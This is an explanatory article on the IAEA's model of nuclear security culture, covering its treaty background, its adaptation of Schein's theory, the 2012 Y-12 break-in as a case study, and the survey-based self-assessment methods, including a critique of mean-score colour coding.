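# The IAEA's Model of Nuclear Security Culture: Nuclear Security Series No. 7 and Its Successor Guidance

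## What is nuclear security culture, and why did the IAEA write a guide to it?

Nuclear security culture is the set of beliefs, habits and management practices that lead people in nuclear organizations to guard against theft and sabotage. The main international text on it is *Nuclear Security Culture*, a 37-page guide that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in 2008 as No. 7 in its Nuclear Security Series. The IAEA is an intergovernmental organization in Vienna that promotes peaceful nuclear technology, supports nuclear safety and works to keep nuclear material out of weapons. The guide's model of a good security culture adapts the management scholar Edgar Schein's theory of organizations. In 2017 the IAEA published guidance on assessing a security culture, and in 2021 it published guidance on strengthening one.

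Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other deliberate unauthorized acts that involve nuclear material, other radioactive material or the places that hold them. The 2008 guide warns that criminals or terrorists might get hold of a nuclear weapon, or of material for an improvised one. They might also use radioactive material to harm people directly, scatter it with a "dirty bomb", or sabotage a facility or shipment so that it releases radioactive material.

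Some of these people may already work at the site. An insider is a person with authorized access who could commit theft or sabotage, or help an outside attacker. Fences and guards mainly protect against outsiders, whereas an insider has a badge to enter and may know which alarms are out of order. Much of the protection against insiders comes from other people, such as a colleague who notices that the material accounts do not add up. The hardware also depends on people, since even a well-designed system degrades when operators skip its procedures. The IAEA concludes in the guide that the whole security regime "stands or falls because of the people involved and their leaders".

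The IAEA formally defines nuclear security culture as the "assembly of characteristics, attitudes and behaviour of individuals, organizations and institutions" that supports and enhances nuclear security. This broad definition covers what people think as well as what they do, and it applies to ministries and regulators as well as power plants. It also defines security culture by its function. If habits count as security culture only when they help security, then the claim that security culture improves security is partly true by definition. Whether the particular features on the IAEA's list improve security is still an empirical question.

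### Safety culture and security culture

The IAEA modelled the idea of security culture on safety culture. The term "safety culture" came into use in the nuclear field after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, which an advisory group to the IAEA blamed partly on attitudes to safety at the plant. The standard definition is the characteristics and attitudes which ensure that safety issues, "as an overriding priority", receive "the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA first defined security culture in a 2001 footnote, which uses nearly the same wording but replaces safety with "physical protection" and omits the overriding priority. By 2008 the IAEA had added behaviour and institutions to the definition.

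Safety culture and security culture both call for a questioning attitude, rigorous and prudent work, and communication in both directions between staff and management. They differ in that safety deals with equipment failure and honest mistakes, while security deals with adversaries who intend harm. Publishing the causes of an accident helps everyone avoid the next one, but security has to account for adversaries reading the same publication.

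The guide says everyone should share safety information openly, but its advice for security is to respond at once to a real or suspected threat and then discuss it only with authorized persons who need to know. For example, a plant that finds a defective valve would normally warn every other plant that uses the model, while a plant that finds a blind spot in its camera coverage would tell its security staff and very few others. Managers should still encourage employees to report what they notice to the security staff.

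The same employees work within both the safety and security cultures, and the IAEA concedes that the requirements will sometimes differ. Its remedy is to give senior managers the authority to settle conflicts between safety, security and operations according to the overall risk, but it gives them no rule for deciding. The Agency has not merged the two fields since. At the 2025 meeting of the committee that oversees the Nuclear Security Series, members agreed to keep separate but coordinated frameworks for safety and security, according to *Chair's report* (2025), a summary by the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), an industry body. Meanwhile, the Agency is drafting its first joint guide on the interface between them, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025).

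### From a working group to a treaty

The guide grew out of an effort to close gaps in the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM). The treaty, in force since 1987, set levels of protection only for nuclear material in international transport and did not require states to protect reactors or other facilities. The IAEA's recommendations on physical protection (INFCIRC/225) covered those facilities, but states could choose whether to follow them.

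In November 1999 the IAEA's Director General convened an expert meeting to discuss whether the Convention needed revision. A working group of that meeting, which met from 26 to 30 June 2000, asked the Agency's staff to extract the basic principles from INFCIRC/225. The staff produced twelve, lettered A to L, with help from national experts. According to ASNO, Australia's safeguards office, the drafters also drew on work done for the 1994 nuclear safety convention, which may explain why the footnote on security culture reads so much like a description of safety culture.

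Under Fundamental Principle F, all organizations involved in physical protection "should give due priority to the security culture ...", so that it takes effect throughout the organization. The IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, received the principles in GOV/2001/41, a paper dated 15 August 2001. The Agency later reproduced that paper in *Measures to Improve the Security of Nuclear Materials and Other Radioactive Materials* (2001).

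The Board took up the paper on 11 September 2001 and endorsed the principles. Principle F had been in print for almost four weeks before that day's attacks on New York and Washington, so the attacks did not prompt it. The August paper does not contain the word "terrorism". The experts had also recommended, in May 2001, that an amended treaty cover domestic storage and protection against sabotage.

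The attacks changed the work around the principle rather than the principle itself. Ten days later the General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, adopted resolution GC(45)/RES/14 (2001), which welcomed the Board's endorsement and encouraged states to apply the principles. It also asked the Director General to review the Agency's programmes thoroughly in order to strengthen its work against nuclear terrorism. The Board received a report on that subject on 30 November, according to the IAEA's *Summary of Report on Protection Against Nuclear Terrorism* (2001), and afterwards approved an action plan in principle. Physical protection was now, in the words of the IAEA announcement, "the first line of defense against nuclear terrorism".

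The attacks also influenced the treaty, though the wording of Principle F stayed the same from 2001 to 2005. The August 2001 paper had linked physical protection to non-proliferation, public health and the environment. The preamble to the 2005 Amendment added counter-terrorism and expressed deep concern about the "worldwide escalation of acts of terrorism".

It is harder to say whether the attacks also led to the Amendment. On 11 September some Board members still wanted more study before concluding that the Convention needed revising, and ASNO had reported that some of the experts were unconvinced too. Less than four years later the parties adopted the Amendment by consensus. The attacks probably reduced the earlier hesitation, but drafting was already under way and might have produced the Amendment without them, though more slowly.

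Meanwhile, the concept of security culture had spread beyond nuclear material. Under the IAEA's 2004 Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources, which covers sources such as those in cancer clinics, every state should promote both safety culture and security culture. In March 2005, an IAEA conference in London included "embedding a nuclear security culture throughout the organizations involved" among the fundamental principles of nuclear security. The CPPNM Amendment followed on 8 July 2005.

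By then officials had endorsed security culture at least four times, but hardly anyone had defined it. The Amendment defines "nuclear facility" and "sabotage" but drops the 2001 footnote, so the treaty contains a principle about security culture but no definition of it. The 2008 guide was meant to fill this gap. In its introduction, the IAEA reviews the earlier texts and treats them as the basis for a clear concept of what security culture is and how to develop it.

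### What binds states, and what only advises them

The Amendment took almost eleven years to enter into force, because two thirds of the Convention's parties had to join it first. Nicaragua's ratification on 8 April 2016 met that threshold, with 102 of 152 parties, and the Amendment took effect on 8 May. By 25 April 2025 it had 138 parties, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* lists the same total, including Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Thirty of the listed countries have a working nuclear power plant. Iran, which has a power reactor at Bushehr, is not listed.

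The legal duty is binding but weak. Under Article 2A, each party "shall" maintain a physical protection regime. In doing so it "shall" apply the Fundamental Principles, but only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Principle F is also softly worded, since organizations "should" give security culture "due priority". A government could therefore defend itself fairly easily if it had done a little about security culture, though it would find it hard to claim compliance if it had done nothing.

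No one outside the country checks its security culture either. In May 2001 the experts listed what the amended treaty should leave out, including peer review, compulsory international oversight, reports to other states on how protection works in practice, and any compulsory use of INFCIRC/225. They wanted physical protection to remain a national responsibility. The parties must inform the IAEA of the laws that give effect to the Convention, and they hold review conferences, the next in April 2027, but neither involves inspecting a country's security culture.

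The 2008 guide is not legally binding. The Nuclear Security Series has four tiers, from top to bottom: Fundamentals, Recommendations, Implementing Guides such as No. 7, and Technical Guidance. Even the Recommendations, one tier above the guide, are not binding on member states, as Case Lackner (2025) points out in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*. The guide often uses the word "must", which can lead readers who come to it from the treaty to think it is binding. But the IAEA says its list of characteristics is meant "to stimulate further thought rather than to be prescriptive" and expects countries to adapt the list to their own history and management traditions.

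When national regulators draw on the IAEA's advice in their own guidance, it may become something they expect operators to follow. The Hungarian Atomic Energy Authority's *Security culture*, a guideline on complying with the country's security decree, lists the 2008 guide and the amended Convention as legal background. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation cites Principle F in its guidance.

The guide has a wider scope than the amended Convention, which applies to civilian nuclear material and facilities. The IAEA wrote the guide for anyone who handles radioactive material, including hospitals, transport firms and customs posts. For radioactive sources, the closest thing to an obligation is the Code of Conduct, to which 153 states had made a political commitment by 30 June 2025.

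The 2008 text remains the current edition. The catalogue page for the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Culture* (2008) lists no successor, and the 2017 guidance applies the guide's model without replacing it. In 2025 the IAEA was revising the four publications at the top of the Series, Nos 13, 14, 15 and 20, and WNTI's list of revisions did not include No. 7. The revision of No. 13, the current version of INFCIRC/225, could still affect the guide. Case Lackner proposes adding a sentence to No. 13 saying that organizations should regularly assess their own security culture. This would move advice now found in the lower tiers into the publication that regulators treat as most authoritative.

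### Who does what

The guide divides responsibility among six groups. The State comes first because it alone is responsible for the security regime within its country. It bases policy on its current view of the threat, writes the laws, decides which information is sensitive and specifies how employers should judge whether staff are trustworthy. It must also make clear which body does what, since security can involve the regulator, the police, the intelligence services, customs and the health ministry. The guide recognizes limits to what law can achieve, describing a culture as "hard to either impose or cultivate", but says that training, example and orderly procedures can foster it.

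Organizations turn state policy into their own policies. Each needs a written security policy that gives security high priority, "even overriding operational demands". Each must also appoint a person responsible for security who has the authority, independence and money to do the job and reports to the top manager or another senior manager. An outsider can check these structural requirements fairly easily.

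Much more of the guide concerns managers. They have to persuade staff that a credible threat exists and that security matters, which is difficult at a site where nothing has happened for twenty years. They set standards, follow the rules themselves, reward vigilance, run drills and arrange independent audits. They should also see that guards have career prospects, since bored or resentful guards are themselves a security weakness. Because culture "evolves slowly and resists change", the IAEA expects managers to keep up this effort permanently.

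Under the guide, personnel must follow procedures and protect information, but compliance alone is not enough. They should also stay alert and ask questions, and they are accountable for their own behaviour.

The guide is vaguest about the public's role. People should know that security is a key consideration in running a plant, and authorities can release general information that would not help an attacker. A convinced public may strengthen security culture "through its attitudes or actions", but the guide gives no example of how. The international community supplies guidance, assessment methods, lessons learned and technical help to states that need them, but it cannot take over the work because the responsibility stays with the State.

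## What does the IAEA model contain, and how does it use Schein's theory?

The IAEA bases the duties it gives managers and staff on Edgar Schein's theory of why people in an organization come to behave alike. The theory comes from his book *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, which had already influenced the nuclear industry's work on safety culture in the 1990s. Schein wanted to explain the cultures organizations have, whereas the IAEA wanted to describe the culture a nuclear organization ought to have. Most of the difficulties in the IAEA's model come from this change of purpose.

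### Schein's three levels

Schein defines culture as "a pattern of shared basic assumptions" that a group learns while solving the problems of surviving in the outside world ("external adaptation") and holding itself together ("internal integration"). When a solution works well enough, the group comes to regard it as valid and teaches it to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. The IAEA quotes this definition in an appendix to its 2017 guidance, *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities*. It adds that when habits seem to bring success, people come to see them as right and then take them for granted.

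Schein sorts culture into three levels. Artefacts are what an observer can see, such as equipment, documents, routines and behaviour. Espoused values are the principles that leaders say they believe in. Underlying assumptions are what people take for granted, often without knowing it, and Schein considers them the essence of a culture. Power Magazine's summary of the theory points out that artefacts are easy to measure but hard to interpret. For example, a guard who checks every badge may believe that an intruder could arrive tonight, or may only want to avoid a reprimand, and an observer would see the same behaviour in either case.

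Schein's account of learning poses a problem for security because attacks are so rare that careless habits appear to work as well as careful ones. A guard who ignores a faulty alarm for a year without an intrusion has a year of evidence that ignoring it is fine. The IAEA lists the absence of security crises among the causes of complacency, and warns that good past performance, or even praise from an assessment team, can make people overconfident. *Cultivating Vigilance Culture* (Kader Ibrahim and Naz, 2024) proposes training with realistic scenarios and regular debriefings, which would give staff some of the experience they do not get at a quiet site.

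### From three levels to five elements

The IAEA's 2008 guide, *NSS No. 7 Nuclear Security Culture*, presents a "three layer model". The model has five elements because the IAEA keeps Schein's two less visible levels whole and divides the artefacts into three groups. The table starts with the foundation.

| Schein's level | IAEA element | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying assumptions | Beliefs and attitudes | A credible threat exists; nuclear security is important |
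| Espoused values | Principles for guiding decisions and behaviour | Motivation; leadership; commitment and responsibility; professionalism and competence; learning and improvement |
| Artefacts | Management systems | Visible security policy; clear roles; planning of work; handling of change; training; work environment; checks on staff trustworthiness; operation and maintenance; information security; record keeping; performance measurement; quality assurance; self-assessment; feedback; contingency plans with drills; relations with the regulator; links to off-site organizations |
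| Artefacts | Leadership behaviour | Setting expectations; using authority properly; making decisions; overseeing work; involving staff; communicating well; improving performance; motivating people |
| Artefacts | Personnel behaviour | Professional conduct; personal accountability; adherence to procedures; teamwork and cooperation; vigilance |

The IAEA's 30 characteristics are the 17 management systems, eight leadership behaviours and five personnel behaviours. They do not include the beliefs or the principles. The text of the 2008 guide describes only 29 of them, because it leaves out record keeping, one of the management systems. The diagram in the IAEA's Spanish edition includes record keeping, as does the version of the diagram that the Agency reproduced in 2017, so the omission was probably an editorial slip. The 2017 guidance supplies the missing description, along with five indicators.

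Dividing the artefacts also changes the theory. Schein treats equipment, leaders' conduct and staff behaviour as visible expressions of the same assumptions. The IAEA describes staff behaviour as the product of leaders' efforts and working management systems, so some artefacts cause others. Leaders' conduct also shapes the beliefs at the model's foundation, which in turn affect conduct. This is all plausible, but if every part influences the others, the model does little to help a manager decide where to start, and it is hard to think of a finding that would contradict it.

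### The two beliefs and the five principles

According to the IAEA, people in a good security culture hold a "deep rooted belief" that there is a credible threat from both insiders and outsiders, and they also believe that nuclear security is important. A person can hold one belief without the other. For example, a hospital physicist may agree that protecting radioactive sources is important but think it absurd that anyone would steal the one in the hospital's basement.

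The IAEA states that an effective security culture "will not exist" without this foundation of beliefs. Beliefs spread as people see what others, particularly top managers, do or fail to do. In 2017 the IAEA named leaders and work experience as their two major sources.

The five principles are supposed to guide decisions at every level. The IAEA defines each of them in a sentence or two:

- **Motivation** depends on people internalizing the right beliefs and values, although support from leaders, colleagues and subordinates also strongly affects how they perform.
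- **Leadership** matters because leaders' expectations influence individual performance more than anything else does.
- **Commitment and responsibility** means that everyone takes personal responsibility for how the security system works.
- **Professionalism and competence** means having the skills for the job, including the ability to respond to emergencies.
- **Learning and improvement** means continual self-assessment and an understanding of why mistakes happen. The 2017 guidance treats this as the key to putting the other principles into practice.

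These fit Schein's category of espoused values only loosely. An organization can espouse learning as a value, but the statement that leaders' expectations matter more than anything else is a factual claim about human behaviour, and the IAEA cites no evidence for it. The IAEA also changes the category's meaning from whatever values leaders profess to the values it wants them to profess.

### What the characteristics look like in practice

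The IAEA describes each characteristic through indicators. The 2008 guide has 120 and the 2017 guidance has more than 300. The added indicators are often more demanding. For example, in 2008 an organization could show it had a visible security policy partly by posting the policy in its offices and making sure staff were familiar with it. Since 2017, staff and contractors should also be able to cite examples that illustrate what the policy means.

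The IAEA regards only two of the 17 management systems, visible security policy and information security, as unique to security. Most of the others add security content to systems that any well-run organization has, such as training and quality assurance. Under "work environment", top managers visit guard posts regularly, especially at night and on weekends. Under "operation and maintenance", the organization compensates for failed security equipment, for example by posting a guard where a camera has broken, and since 2017 it should also set a maximum delay for repairs. The organization judges the trustworthiness of people at every level, including temporary staff and contractors, because an insider's help can defeat any barrier.

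Many of the leadership indicators concern whether managers follow the same procedures as everyone else or use their authority to get around security. The IAEA gives the example of a site that exempts senior staff and important visitors from tiresome access checks, which may lead junior staff to conclude that security is unimportant. Leaders should also explain their decisions and invite dissent. *2012 Nuclear Security Summit in Seoul*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, adds that leaders matter most in societies with paternalistic traditions and centralized decision making. Inviting dissent is presumably also hardest in those societies.

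The IAEA ultimately wants to change how staff behave. Vigilant employees notice, question and quickly report unusual events, and ask for advice when they are unsure whether something matters. Accountable employees do what they have promised or warn their managers that they cannot. The 2008 guide had only two indicators for adherence to procedures: staff follow the procedures, and visible sanctions encourage them to do so. The 2017 guidance has ten, one of which is that security instructions are clear, current and easy to find. Under that indicator, whoever wrote a confusing procedure is partly responsible when somebody ignores it.

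Some of the newer indicators go beyond artefacts. One indicator of vigilance is that staff and contractors "believe that a credible threat exists". This is the model's first underlying assumption, now listed as evidence of a visible behaviour. The statement is easy to include in a survey, but the answers show only what people are willing to say. The Agency concedes that indicators "cannot reveal underlying attitudes" and recommends following them up with other methods.

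### The break-in at Y-12

A break-in at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee shows how the levels are related. On 28 July 2012, three antiwar activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun (Liang, 2012, *Security Snafu*), cut through three fences and defaced the building that holds the site's highly enriched uranium. Y-12 processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons, and it planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. The fullest account of the failures is *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), which the US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General completed a month later.

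The artefacts were bad. A fixed camera covering the place where the activists got in had been out of service for about six months. One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another checked with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and missed the intruders although they were in the picture. When the activists hammered on the wall, officers took them for maintenance workers. The officers said crews often turned up in the dark without warning, but the site had a formal process for approving such work, and the Inspector General could not reconcile the two. The first officer to reach the scene did not notice the activists until they walked up to his vehicle and "surrendered".

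Y-12 had nevertheless long been known as one of the most secure facilities in the country, and senior officials considered it one of the most innovative and higher-performing sites in the weapons complex. Its quarterly reports were favourable, but they relied on the contractors' self-assessments. The Energy Department required sites to start repairing critical equipment within 24 hours, but Y-12 did not class its cameras as critical. A senior contractor official first gave a repair time of five to ten days for critical items, then acknowledged that the site treated repair times as a goal. In Schein's terms, the artefacts did not match the espoused value of a very high standard of protection.

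The underlying assumptions have to be inferred. Officers behaved as if an alarm were probably false and a noise at night probably harmless. They would have learned this from frequent false alarms, and a senior official thought that the false alarms and the overuse of compensatory measures might have made the guards complacent. The Inspector General perceived unjustified confidence in the site's security but was cautious about the word "culture", and attributed the view that Y-12 had a security culture problem to "some observers".

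There is also some evidence of older habits. The DOE Office of Inspector General later reported that an inspector preparing to test the guards after the break-in found a copy of the next day's test in a guard force official's patrol vehicle. In 2004 the same office had found that two guards saw computer simulations of test scenarios in advance, and it had received information about improper conduct in such tests going back to the mid-1980s. Schein's theory would lead one to expect a habit to outlast the people who started it. But one would also expect this wherever people are rewarded for passing the test and get into trouble for failing it, whatever they assume about the threat.

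The IAEA model therefore describes the break-in well, but this does not test the model, because an analyst with 30 characteristics to choose from can find several that were weak at almost any site after something has gone wrong. A proper test would involve rating the cultures of several sites beforehand and then checking whether those with weaker cultures did worse in unannounced exercises. Some explanations of the Y-12 break-in also need no theory of culture. One company maintained the cameras while another, under a separate contract, employed the guards. The guard contractor had cut patrols after a government instruction to plan for less money, and the builders had left out an extra barrier, which some officials attributed to the budget. Afterwards the government combined the contracts, and the site added fortifications and worked to reduce false alarms. Given these changes, nobody could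 say how much of any improvement in security came from a change in beliefs.

### Can managers prescribe a culture?

In Schein's theory, an investigator discovers underlying assumptions. The IAEA names two of them in advance and asks managers to instil them. When a manager announces that a credible threat exists, prints that statement in a training manual and asks staff to agree with it, the statement is an espoused value. It becomes an underlying assumption only if staff start to act on it without thinking. The model cannot guarantee that they will, and staff who have only learned the right answer may look much like staff who believe it.

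The IAEA can reasonably list the assumptions a good culture would contain without claiming that any particular site has them, and leave investigators to find out. Such a list may even be useful because culture is unconscious. Caroline Pike, who advises national experts on safety culture at the IAEA, told World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* that culture "often affects our behaviour unconsciously", and concluded that organizations need behavioural indicators to judge its strength. Indicators give people something definite to look for, but they are less useful for discovering an assumption that nobody thought to list, such as the belief at Y-12 that people hammering on the wall at night must be maintenance workers.

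Some organizational scholars doubt that managers can design a culture at all. In 1983 Linda Smircich distinguished between treating culture as something an organization has, which managers might adjust, and as something an organization is. On the second view, managers are part of the culture and cannot simply change it from outside. In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), the sociologist Susan Silbey raised a related objection to safety culture, arguing that culture emerges from what people do together and is too unpredictable to serve as a tool for preventing accidents. She also thought that talk of safety culture tends to focus on the attitudes of low-ranking workers and neglect differences in power.

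The IAEA's own position is mixed. In its 2017 guidance, it writes that leaders "imprint" assumptions on their subordinates and that culture tends to reflect leaders' intentions. A few pages earlier, it tells managers to "[n]ever start with the idea of changing culture", but to start with a specific problem and then ask whether the existing culture helps or hinders a solution. It adds that people will not fully adopt a new culture unless it works better and benefits them over time. This advice is closer to Schein's theory, in which a group keeps what has worked, and by giving it the IAEA concedes a good deal to the sceptics.

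Practitioners tend to be more confident. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Brazil-U.S. Workshop on Strengthening the Culture of Nuclear Safety and Security* (2015), Admiral Ellis complained that complicated definitions had made people think a nuclear culture was too hard to shape. He disagreed, because a culture simply reflects an organization's practices, real values, shared experiences and leadership. Leaders can change practices, and that may be enough to get a camera repaired, but it is disputed whether beliefs change as a result. Ellis assumes that they do.

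Another objection is that the model treats an organization as having one culture. Joanne Martin argued in *Cultures in Organizations* (1992) that researchers who look only for shared beliefs miss ambiguity and conflict between groups. The IAEA partly accepts this, telling assessors to expect subcultures, especially between security staff and everyone else, who may regard security as somebody else's job. Language can encourage that attitude. When Hungary ratified the CPPNM, its translators rendered security culture as "guarding culture", and the Hungarian Atomic Energy Authority has had to explain that the idea is much wider. But the IAEA's advice to view security culture as "the sum of these two subcultures" does little to help assessors predict how the two will interact, for example when a guard who believes in the threat asks an engineer who does not to open a bag.

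The IAEA's most general reply to the charge that it imposes one culture on every country is that its list of characteristics should prompt reflection and that organizations may adapt it. This answers the charge for the characteristics, but not for the two beliefs, which the Agency treats as indispensable. Regulators can also discourage adaptation. When a Hungarian operator departs from the methods in the national guideline, which follows the IAEA model closely, the authority examines the alternative in depth. That may mean a longer procedure, outside experts and extra costs, so a cautious operator has good reason to use the guideline's methods.

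### Trust and suspicion

Under the model, staff should trust their colleagues and also watch them. After an error, the IAEA wants managers to ask "What went wrong?" instead of who was at fault, so that the site improves. Staff should deal with one another openly and, in the guidance since 2017, feel safe from reprisal when they report errors. But the same lists include visible sanctions against people who break procedures. Managers learn to recognize "high risk behavioural symptoms" in their staff, and everyone is responsible for reporting unusual occurrences.

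Safety culture has a milder version of this problem, since managers there also have to decide when a mistake deserves punishment. In security, an apparent mistake may also be deliberate. An insider who leaves a door unlocked for an accomplice will say that he forgot, and at first a manager may have no way to know whether he is telling the truth. Asking only what went wrong could protect the insider, but treating every unlocked door as possible sabotage would teach honest employees to keep quiet about their mistakes, and the site would lose reports that might have exposed him.

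The IAEA's main compromise is to reduce the penalty when people report their own violations. This helps an employee who forgot to secure a door more than it helps a colleague who noticed and must decide whether to get a friend into trouble. Screening creates a similar difficulty. It should identify risk factors such as mental illness and drug or alcohol abuse, but an employee who expects to lose site access after admitting to depression has a strong reason to hide it. The indicator lists do not settle how a manager should handle such a case.

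Security suffers when staff don't report problems. In the years after 11 September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) dealt with a case in which security officers slept in a "ready room" during their shift at a nuclear power plant. It traced most of the weaknesses in this and similar cases to problems such as poor management oversight, complacency and barriers to raising security concerns. Others on the shift were best placed to report the sleeping officers, but had to keep working with them.

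At Y-12, blame quickly settled on one person. Within two weeks of the break-in, a guard with 30 years' experience at nuclear weapons sites received a dismissal letter. *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, published by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes him as the one who did his job and apprehended the activists. The Inspector General was much more critical of the first officer at the scene, who did not draw a weapon and let the activists take things out of their backpacks. Even on this harsher account, that officer had not left the camera broken for six months or written the favourable reports. Other guards could reasonably have concluded that when security fails, the guard closest to the incident takes the blame.

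## How does an organization assess and strengthen its security culture?

An organization cannot assess its security culture unless its staff speak frankly. Guards who have watched a colleague take the blame for a security failure, for example, may not want to tell managers what else is wrong at the site. In its 2017 guidance on self-assessment, the IAEA therefore treats voluntary participation and confidential answers as essential. The survey is anonymous, interviewees may decline to comment, and the assessment team should work out beforehand how confidentiality could fail and how to prevent that.

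Voluntary participation could make the culture look better than it is, because employees who volunteer may care more about security than those who decline. Confidentiality is also hard to keep if an interviewee mentions a weakness that an attacker could exploit immediately. The IAEA lets managers and the team decide how to handle sensitive information from interviews.

### The six stages

Managers can begin by going through the IAEA's indicators themselves, using documents and observations they already have. If they decide on a full assessment, it has six stages:

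1. Senior managers announce the assessment, explain how they will use the results, and set up a team of trained staff from different departments. An independent expert may help with the first few assessments.
2. The team and senior managers write a plan, choosing methods that suit the budget, the time available and the amount of disruption the site can tolerate.
3. The team collects data, for example through a survey followed by interviews, while also reviewing documents and observing people at work.
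4. The team lists possible problems, proposes explanations and tests them against further evidence. It draws conclusions from the survey and the interviews separately before comparing them.
5. The team sorts its findings into green for strengths, yellow for gaps and red for serious problems that need attention first.
6. The team reports to managers, joins them in presenting the main findings to staff, and helps to develop an action plan.

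Senior managers choose the topic of the assessment in consultation with security staff and the national authorities. They also agree to the team's membership and hear the findings first. Their involvement makes it more likely that somebody will act on the results, but also makes it awkward for the team to report that senior managers are the problem.

### What the four methods can reveal

A survey reaches many people quickly and lets them criticize anonymously. But the team then cannot ask respondents what their answers meant, and two people may understand the same statement differently. Some respondents may also know too little about the subject to judge.

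Interviews are better for finding out why people behave as they do. The IAEA suggests interviewing 5 to 10 per cent of the target population. Its advice focuses on semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares some questions but follows up on the answers. The interviewer should not be a friend or relative of the interviewee, or belong to the same chain of command. Even so, interviewers can steer people without meaning to, and interviewees may say what they think managers want to hear. Teams can also hold group discussions, which help people form opinions about things they had not considered. Some participants change their minds during the discussion, so it may alter the attitudes the team is trying to assess.

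Document review can expose a gap between what an organization has decided to do and what it does. If reports show the same breach recurring, the cause may lie in leadership or in a failure to learn. But documents may be one-sided. At Y-12, a reviewer who relied on the favourable quarterly reports would have found little wrong. Managers may also not let the team see classified documents.

Assessors can observe what people do, but not their reasons for doing it. In one of the IAEA's examples, a security officer makes contractors take off their coats at a checkpoint but lets employees keep theirs on. The officer might trust colleagues more than strangers, or might want to keep the queue moving. People also tend to behave better when they know someone is watching. In the IAEA's view, earlier records are therefore often more reliable than observations made during a well-publicized assessment.

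Because each method has gaps, the Agency recommends combining them. This helps most when the methods have different weaknesses. A survey and an interview both depend on what employees choose to disclose, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between a survey and an unannounced observation.

### From an indicator to a score

A survey usually concentrates on a characteristic that managers suspect is weak. In an IAEA example, a routine audit has found that staff often fail to comply with rules, so the team chooses "adherence to procedures". It takes the indicators for that characteristic and adds related ones, such as those on training and management oversight, for a total of 25 to 35.

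Gariazzo's *Nuclear Security Culture Self Assessment Tools* (2019) describes indicators as benchmarks for evaluating the characteristics. The IAEA suggests that users of radioactive sources may need some indicators of their own. Similarly, the abstract of *Enhancing Nuclear Security Culture and Physical Protection in Facilities housing radioactive sources* (2025) calls the IAEA's guidance the best available, but generic.

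The team then turns the indicators into statements that employees can agree or disagree with. Each statement should cover a single topic, and some should be personal. For example, one indicator is that staff promptly report any discrepancies they discover in how people carry out security procedures. In the survey, this becomes "I promptly report them to management". The personal wording is easier to answer, but it also makes it easier for people to overstate how well they behave.

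Simplifying an indicator can also remove an important part of it. Under one indicator, leaders inspect work in person and correct the deficiencies they find. In the IAEA's survey version, respondents report only whether they have witnessed the inspections, so a manager who saw the same broken camera every week and never had it fixed would still score well.

Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Those with no opinion should answer 4 and explain why, while those who know nothing about the subject should tick "not applicable". The team then averages the scores for each statement, leaving out the "not applicable" answers. A mean below 4 is red, from 4 to 5 is yellow, and above 5 is green.

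These boundaries are conventions, and the same opinions could come out green on one scale and yellow on another. The IAEA also offers a scale from 0 to 10, on which green starts at 8, or 80 per cent of the way up. On the seven-point scale, it starts just above 5, or 67 per cent of the way up.

All the survey statements should be positive, so that disagreement always points to a weakness. This makes scoring simple, but some people tend to agree with any statement, which always improves the score when every statement is positive. The IAEA estimates that 25 to 35 statements take 40 to 60 minutes and warns that too many will tire people, yet its own sample survey has 50.

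### When the average hides a split

The IAEA gives two examples of how 100 people might answer a statement. The table shows both examples and a third, invented case in which 60 people strongly agree and 40 somewhat disagree.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean | Colour | People who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA example of convergent views | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 26 | 6 | 5.08 | Green | 8 |
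| IAEA example of conflicting views | 1 | 6 | 12 | 9 | 44 | 23 | 5 | 4.78 | Yellow | 19 |
| Invented case | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 5.40 | Green | 40 |

In the first example the scores add up to 1 + 4 + 15 + 40 + 250 + 156 + 42 = 508, and dividing by 100 gives a mean of 5.08, which is only just green. If nine more people had answered 4 because they had no opinion, the mean would have dropped to 4.99 and the statement would have turned yellow, although nobody would have become more critical.

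The invented case has the highest mean of the three and by far the most disagreement. A manager who looked only at the colours would worry about the second case and ignore the third. At a real site, the 40 people who disagree might be the entire guard force.

One of the IAEA's ways to catch this is for the team to plot the answers to each statement as a histogram, with one bar for each score. One peak on the right means that most people agree, while two peaks suggest that the workforce is divided. The invented case would be easy to spot, with tall bars at 3 and 7. But small peaks can be accidental. The IAEA's example of conflicting views has a peak at 3 because 12 people chose that score and only nine chose 4. If two of those 12 had chosen 4 instead, that peak would have disappeared.

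Respondents also state on the survey form whether they belong to the security staff. If the 40 critics in the invented case were all guards and the other 60 respondents were not, the guards' mean would be 3 and everyone else's would be 7. Respondents give no other personal information, so the results would not show a split between day and night shifts. Even this one question could weaken anonymity at a hospital with only two security officers.

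Interviews come next. The team uses the survey to decide what to ask about and tries to find out who disagrees and why. The IAEA illustrates this with a case study of an organization where many people agreed that "Security is a clearly recognized value in the organization" and many others disagreed. The team considered four explanations:

- Security staff and other staff had conflicting subcultures.
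- New employees were slow to adopt the organization's culture.
- Senior managers failed to act as role models.
- Communication was poor.

After more interviews and discussion, the team rejected the first two explanations. It concluded that senior managers' conduct and poor communication were connected and together could explain the split. The case is illustrative, and a real team would also have had to tell senior managers that they were part of the problem. The IAEA does not name a site or describe the evidence that ruled out the other explanations, so the case shows how a team might reason but not that the method finds the right cause.

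### How far can an organization trust the result?

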